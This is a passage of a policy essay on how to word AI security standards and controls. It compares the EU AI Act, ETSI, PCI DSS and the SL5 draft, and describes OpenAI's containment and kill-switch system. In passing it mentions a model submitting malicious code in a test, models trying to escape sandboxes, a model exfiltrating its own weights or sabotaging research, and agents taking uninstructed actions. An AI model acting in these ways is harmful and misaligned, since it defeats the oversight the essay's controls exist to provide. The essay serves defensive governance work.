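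In the last row, the company can hardly predict the outcome. It has a 25% chance of liability even with high care and a 65% chance of paying nothing with low care, so it takes no precautions. A duty such as "maintain adequate safeguards for AI systems" could easily have this effect if few regulators investigate and their decisions seem arbitrary. Hospitals that saw HHS fine M.D. Anderson over $4 million and Cedars-Sinai nothing might well have concluded that its decisions were hard to predict.

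Higher damages can correct the problem. If the court doubled them in the last row, low care would cost the company 280, moderate care 220 and high care 250, so it would choose moderate care again. But the LabMD judges wanted clearer wording because the penalties were so severe. A legislature that combines a very vague duty with very large penalties may improve incentives in theory, but the law may not survive a court challenge.

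The example also assumes the company knows the odds. For a risk that nobody has described, it can't estimate the harm either, and it may leave that risk out of the calculation.

### Article 15 and the draft European standard

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty much like the ones in these cases. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their technical protections must also suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks".

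The EU usually leaves the details of such duties to its standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard, prEN 18282, for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company could still comply in another way, but it would have to show that its approach meets those requirements.

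CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *Artificial intelligence*, is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection adequately meets its goal, which the LabMD order lacked. The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs crafted to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it has separate headings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, 25 in all. It also has a chapter on testing, with a heading for acceptance criteria. Threats to generative AI, including large language models, have one heading at the end of the chapter on measures.

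The principles for applying the standard reintroduce some of the looseness. A company may use "alternative measures" where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided that it can justify them in its technical documentation. The stated aim is still "an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience", which repeats the word "appropriate" that the standard is supposed to explain. The draft does define "circumstances" as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and it requires companies to document them. An assessor will therefore have a written justification to examine, but experts could still disagree about whether it is good.

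In their draft standard, CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that techniques are still evolving and that nobody can eliminate every risk. To allow for new threats, they include steps for identifying threats and vulnerabilities as well as measures against known attacks. But they define cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", and no third party had attacked the model that submitted malicious code to a real project in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test. The draft's definition of an incident could cover such harm because it doesn't mention an attacker, but the definition of what companies must protect against doesn't cover it. Article 15's separate robustness requirement might fill the gap, but this standard was not written for that requirement.

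The draft was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but did not until May 2026, and CEN now lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The EU has also postponed the duties. According to National Law Review's July 2026 article on the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If CEN keeps to its schedule, companies in the first group will have almost eleven months to study the final text. Until the duties apply, no authority can penalise companies for falling short of an "appropriate" level under Article 15, so there are no decisions on what "appropriate" means.

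### When voluntary guidance becomes binding

Unlike Article 15, NIST's AI overlays bind a private firm only if a contract or another law adopts them. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that predicts which patients will miss appointments, and the contract requires the supplier to follow NIST's overlay. The supplier retrains the model on new data but doesn't scan it for vulnerabilities, and an attacker breaks in. The two sides will argue about whether the retraining was a "significant" change that required a scan. NIST wrote the word for organisations that would interpret it for themselves, but here a judge may have to choose between competing interpretations. The hospital and supplier could have avoided this dispute by stating in the contract that any retraining counts as significant.

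Guidance can also matter in court when no contract mentions it. The FTC's 2007 guidebook was only advice, but the Third Circuit partly relied on it in finding that Wyndham could have foreseen the lawsuit. A court could treat NIST's overlays the same way, and specific advice would be more useful to it. Wyndham could compare its own network with the advice to "use a firewall" in a way it could not have with "maintain appropriate safeguards."

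A company can even bind itself to a loosely worded standard by publicly claiming to meet it. Wyndham's website told customers that it protected their data with "industry standard practices", and the FTC sued the company for deception as well as unfairness. A developer that advertises its compliance with NIST's voluntary guidance runs a similar risk.

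## Ways to combine broad wording with exact requirements

The FTC had both a broad duty and some exact advice to use against Wyndham, though nobody had designed them to work together. Drafters can plan such a combination from the start, as they did in three recent security standards. These standards differ in which parts are broad and which are exact.

### Principles with provisions under them

The most conventional design is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI. The UK government meant its own voluntary code to be the basis for ETSI's work, according to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

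The ETSI standard has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, with 72 numbered provisions under them. A principle can be as short as "Secure the infrastructure". The provisions are more specific and use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. For nearly every principle, ETSI names the kinds of organisation mainly responsible, such as developers or system operators.

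Some provisions are exact, such as the documentation principle's requirement that developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The recipient can therefore detect tampering without knowing who did it or why, and an assessor can easily check whether the developer released the hashes.

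Other provisions are nearly as broad as the principles. Developers and operators have to make sure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". "Unexpected inputs" would have covered prompt injection before anybody described it, but ETSI doesn't specify how well a system has to withstand them.

ETSI's choice between "shall" and "should" matters a great deal for unforeseen risks. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, so a firm could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to specific attacks on AI systems, but ETSI only recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state", which would help whatever the cause. ETSI does require firms to create and test an incident plan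 and a recovery plan.

Operators also decide which controls to apply based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk, so they have the same reason to choose weak safeguards as they do when filling in a blank in a NIST control.

### A fixed objective and a free choice of method

PCI DSS, the payment card standard that Stevens and colleagues audited, has let firms choose between two approaches since version 4.0. Under the "defined approach", a firm does what each requirement states. PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, explains in *Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* that a firm using the "customised approach" instead meets a stated objective using its own method.

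Suppose a requirement is that firms change passwords every 90 days, and its objective is to make stolen passwords useless quickly. A firm could meet the objective with codes that expire after one use.

In return for this freedom, the firm has to produce evidence. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, requirement 12.3.2 says the firm must do a risk analysis for each requirement it meets in its own way. Senior management must approve the evidence, and the firm must repeat the analysis "at least once every 12 months". The assessor must design new tests for the firm's method. In later guidance, PCI SSC adds that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it.

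PCI SSC's *Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization* recommends the customised approach for firms with strong risk management and warns that it takes more work at the start. A firm that needs an assessor's help to design a control may be a poor candidate, and a firm that finds during an assessment that it has missed a requirement shouldn't use the approach to excuse the gap. These conditions make sense if, as the experts in the audit of AI frameworks thought, loose wording does less harm when the reader already knows the job.

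The customised approach deals well with outdated methods but does much less about unforeseen risks. A firm on the defined approach can keep following the stated requirement even after a better method appears. Each objective also belongs to an existing requirement, so a danger that no requirement addresses has no objective either.

### A stated attacker and concrete measures

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) specifies how strong an attacker the safeguards should be able to stop. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI developers to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The attacker it describes is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft lists general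 routes of attack, such as insiders and suppliers, but doesn't try to list everything such an attacker might do.

This description of the attacker helps drafters decide how much protection to require, but an assessor can hardly test a system against that attacker. Instead, the assessor can check the measures, which the task force wrote as an overlay on NIST's catalogue.

The strictest requirements apply to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. NIST's control CM-7(5) already requires organisations to block all software except approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues add that "Interactive coding environments are prohibited within Weight Enclaves", and that all code must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it enters an enclave.

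They also add a method to SC-7(10), the NIST control that requires organisations to prevent exfiltration without specifying how. Hardware has to limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to copy the weights is then

time = size of the weights / maximum rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the outgoing connection is limited to 1 million bits per second. Copying the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A limit of 100,000 bits per second would extend this to about two and a half years while still allowing roughly 2,000 words of plain text per second. The limit works equally well against a spy, a dishonest engineer or the model itself, whatever technique they use, as long as the data has to cross that connection.

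But the draft doesn't specify the limit. Developers are expected to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and the task force lists the threshold among its open questions. A limit that delays a thief by 93 days would do little against an attacker who can spend years. The method also depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and it doesn't stop a model from sabotaging research from inside. The drafters acknowledge that the method could make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

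| | ETSI EN 304 223 | PCI DSS customised approach | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left broad** | Principles and some provisions | Method | Attacker's techniques |
| **Fixed** | Some measures and the kinds of organisation responsible | Objective and the evidence required | Attacker's strength and many measures |
| **Who settles the rest** | Developers and operators | The firm, subject to an independent assessor | The AI developer |

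### Starting with principles and adding rules

A drafter can also change the mix of broad wording and exact requirements over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). One of its example principles is that such systems "should be safe and secure", which is a legal standard in Kaplow's sense. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol.

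Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. The right level of detail can differ between requirements, so a regulator might write a rule for reporting incidents while still relying on a principle for testing.

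The main argument for waiting to write a specific rule is that an early one can lock in the wrong practice. For example, a rule might require developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. A developer that found a safer method would have to break the rule or use both methods. Under the earlier cost model, a rule becomes worth writing once people know enough to write one that misses few cases.

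The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a reader who disputes them might prefer more rules. The assumption that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly has held up well, as the incidents of July and September 2026 suggest. The assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information is harder to reconcile with the advice that they should supervise developers closely. Schuett and colleagues reply that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. That is plausible, but to judge those practices a regulator would still need many teams like the one METR sent to Anthropic.

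Supervision is essential to the proposal because Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. If a government adopts the principles immediately but takes five years to hire the supervisors, developers will interpret the vague duties in their own favour until then. During that time, a few imperfect rules could well be better than unsupervised principles.

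The proposal also assumes that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is probably true of a company with a large legal department, but less likely to be true of a small app developer. The proposal is therefore a weak argument for vague wording in a catalogue that thousands of ordinary organisations use.

The regulator may also never finish the rules. HHS, for example, has not finished revising its encryption rule. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the regulator to either write a rule on a subject or publish its reasons for waiting.

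### Deployment patterns and minimum evidence

Another proposal is to keep the broad text and add an annex describing five "deployment patterns" for generative AI. Jason Stanley suggests this in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, which comments on the draft that NIST published in December 2025. He approves of wording that doesn't depend on a particular technology, because AI products change quickly, but he thinks firms will struggle to apply it unless NIST also describes the kinds of system they actually use.

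| Pattern | Where Stanley expects the main risks |
|---|---|
| Assistants that answer from internal documents | Instructions hidden in a document; leaks of restricted information |
| Copilots that act through tools | Permissions that are too broad; actions that nobody can undo |
| Assistants that read the open web | Hostile pages that influence the system's decisions |
| Helpers that write and run code | Harmful code; access to passwords and networks |
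| Systems that work through many steps | Errors that build up; corrupted memory |

He separates the patterns by what a system can read and change, which accounts it acts under, whether it takes in untrusted content, and whether it keeps any information between steps.

Stanley expects critics to object that it is too early to classify systems that are still changing. He replies that engineers defined levels of driving automation while that technology was changing fast, and that regulators and buyers found them useful even though the levels later needed revision. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone will revise the AI patterns in time.

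Many systems will also fit several patterns, and the five can combine in 31 ways. The water company's maintenance agent already fits two because it acts through tools and works through many steps, and it would fit a third if it looked up spare parts online. Stanley proposes that firms declare every pattern that applies and explain how the patterns interact. His questions will probably stay useful longer than the patterns, because a new kind of product might fit none of the five, but a security team could still ask what it can read and change.

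He also wants NIST to define what counts as rigorous testing, because a record that testing took place proves very little. A firm would describe the system's boundaries and patterns, make a few testable claims, and list its assumptions about attackers. It would set pass marks before testing, state what its methods tend to miss, and identify the changes that would make the results out of date. A system that mostly reads would need the least evidence, and one that can run code or take irreversible actions would need the most. Buyers could ask vendors for a short packet with this information.

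The water company might claim that its agent cannot spend more than $1,000 a day, test this with a thousand attempted orders, and state that any change to the ordering software invalidates the test. Specifying which changes invalidate the test is especially useful because it would prevent disputes like the hospital's over what counts as a "significant" change.

A vendor could still reduce the evidence to paperwork, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's guideline on agents, because it can choose narrow claims that it is sure to pass. Stanley's threat assumptions also concern attackers, so they would not cover AISI's July test, in which nobody attacked the models. A firm could cover such cases by also stating what the system might do on its own initiative.

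### Measures that work without a description

Evidence about a system's limits is valuable only if the limits are good. OpenAI's response to its September incident gives several examples of measures that protect against behaviour nobody has described.

The simplest way to combine broad wording with exact requirements is to limit what a model can reach. In November, OpenAI reported that it trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict each model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to get out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If a model succeeds, the containment has failed, whatever the model was trying to do.

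Such limits become weaker as a model becomes more useful. A model in training doesn't need internet access, but a customer may want it to book a flight. OpenAI therefore relies most on containment during research, when it is less certain about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once staff and customers use the model. A model must pass a safety review before each of these transitions. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

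Halting a model doesn't require anyone to understand its behaviour either. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which the company announced on 9 November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job asks Control Room for an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
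3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, the software refuses the request.

A stop command doesn't rely on the job's own code to work, which matters because researchers change that code all the time. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request. This applies denial by default to the model's output instead of its network connections.

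OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. This requirement combines a broad judgement about safety with the exact condition that each job has an approved case. An assessor can quickly check whether a job meets that condition, but needs much longer to judge whether the case is good.

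Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a job, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests. But those seconds start with the instruction to stop. The total time is

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm quickly in September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run failed to stop automatically and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room could have saved most of that time if somebody had decided promptly. But OpenAI admitted there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. In AISI's July test, detection took three days, so a 35-second halt would have made little difference.

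Once a harm has happened, the remaining option is recovery. An organization can follow ETSI's advice to restore a known good state without knowing what went wrong, but it has to know when the problem began. If false repair records have been entering the water company's data for 60 days and it keeps backups for 30, every backup contains some of them. Restoring a backup also can't undo a data leak.

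### A drafting example

The confusion at OpenAI in September suggests that even a very fast halt needs clear wording about when to use it. A good control to practise on is *Previously Unknown AI & Autonomous Technologies Threats & Risks* (AAT-17.3), one of 1,534 in the Secure Controls Framework, which directly addresses unforeseen risks. It begins "Mechanisms exist to respond to and recover from a previously unknown" risk related to AI or autonomous technologies, and ends "when it is identified".

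The wording of AAT-17.3 closely resembles MANAGE 2.3, an outcome in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and was presumably adapted from it. NIST's version begins "Procedures are followed" instead of "Mechanisms exist". An organisation that has a response plan but ignores it would not meet NIST's outcome but could argue that it complies with AAT-17.3. M.D. Anderson won a similar argument about "a mechanism" for encryption.

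Suppose the water company adopts AAT-17.3 for its maintenance agent. The control covers every kind of unknown AI risk, but an assessor can check little more than whether the company has a plan. The control doesn't require anyone to look for new risks, and the company could argue that a risk was not "previously unknown" because a researcher had once published a paper about it.

The company begins by adding a trigger:

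*The company must respond when a log or an employee shows that the agent has taken an action that nobody instructed.*

This wording borrows from the definition of an incident that three US agencies published in October 2026, but leaves out the vague word "significant". An assessor can now compare the agent's actions with its instructions, and it no longer matters whether anyone had heard of the risk before. But the control no longer covers cases where the agent does too little, such as leaving a failing pump off its list. It also doesn't cover new attacks that the company reads about before they reach its system. And because even trivial actions count, staff may get tired of responding.

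Next comes an owner:

*The shift supervisor is responsible for the response.*

An assessor can check the rota and ask the supervisor what the job involves. If an alert arrives at three in the morning, everybody knows who has to decide. The control loses a little coverage, including problems outside the supervisor's authority, such as a fault on the software supplier's servers. Other employees may also feel that unusual behaviour is no longer their concern.

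The company then adds a time limit:

*Within 15 minutes of the alert, the supervisor must suspend the agent's access to everything it can change. Within two days, the company must restore any records the agent altered.*

The assessor can now compare times in the logs. With the permissions the maintenance team wanted, the agent could spend $100,000 a day, or about $1,000 in 15 minutes at a steady rate. If it placed all 200 orders in the first minute, the time limit would not help, and the company would need a limit on total spending. The control has also become narrower, because "respond" now means suspending access and "recover" means restoring records, but a leak of customers' addresses needs a different response. The deadline starts with the alert, so a slow monitoring system gives the company more time.

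A test can deal with that last problem:

*Ten times a year, someone outside the maintenance team must make a test copy of the agent take an uninstructed action without warning the supervisor, and measure the time from the action to the suspension.*

Without tests, an assessor can see that the company has a procedure, but not whether it works. If the company runs only two tests and passes both, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Ten passes out of ten would lower that limit to 26%, which is still high for a dangerous system. Testing doesn't change which risks the control's wording covers, but it may narrow what the control covers in practice, because staff will get better at noticing the kinds of action that testers invent and may pay less attention to others.

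The last addition is a revision date:

*The company must review this control by 1 June each year and within 30 days of any real incident. If a review is late, the agent may read data but not change anything until the review is complete.*

The assessor can check the date, and the company has a strong reason to keep to it. But the company can also use a fixed date as an excuse to delay. If researchers describe a new attack in July, it can wait until the following June and still comply, whereas a general duty to keep the control up to date would arguably have required it to act sooner.

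With all five additions, the control is much easier to assess but covers far less than AAT-17.3 did. It applies only when the agent acts without instructions and somebody notices. The company can restore the lost coverage by keeping a broad sentence alongside the exact ones:

*These steps are a minimum. The company must also look for, respond to and recover from any other AI risk that it did not foresee.*

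The two parts need different enforcement. An assessor can fail the company as soon as it misses the 15-minute limit. Under the broad sentence, the company should face penalties only after an assessor has told it what to change, as Hart suggested. For example, if the agent keeps leaving failing pumps off its list, an assessor could require an engineer to inspect 20 pumps a month and compare the results with the agent's proposals. At the next review, the company could add that inspection to the control.
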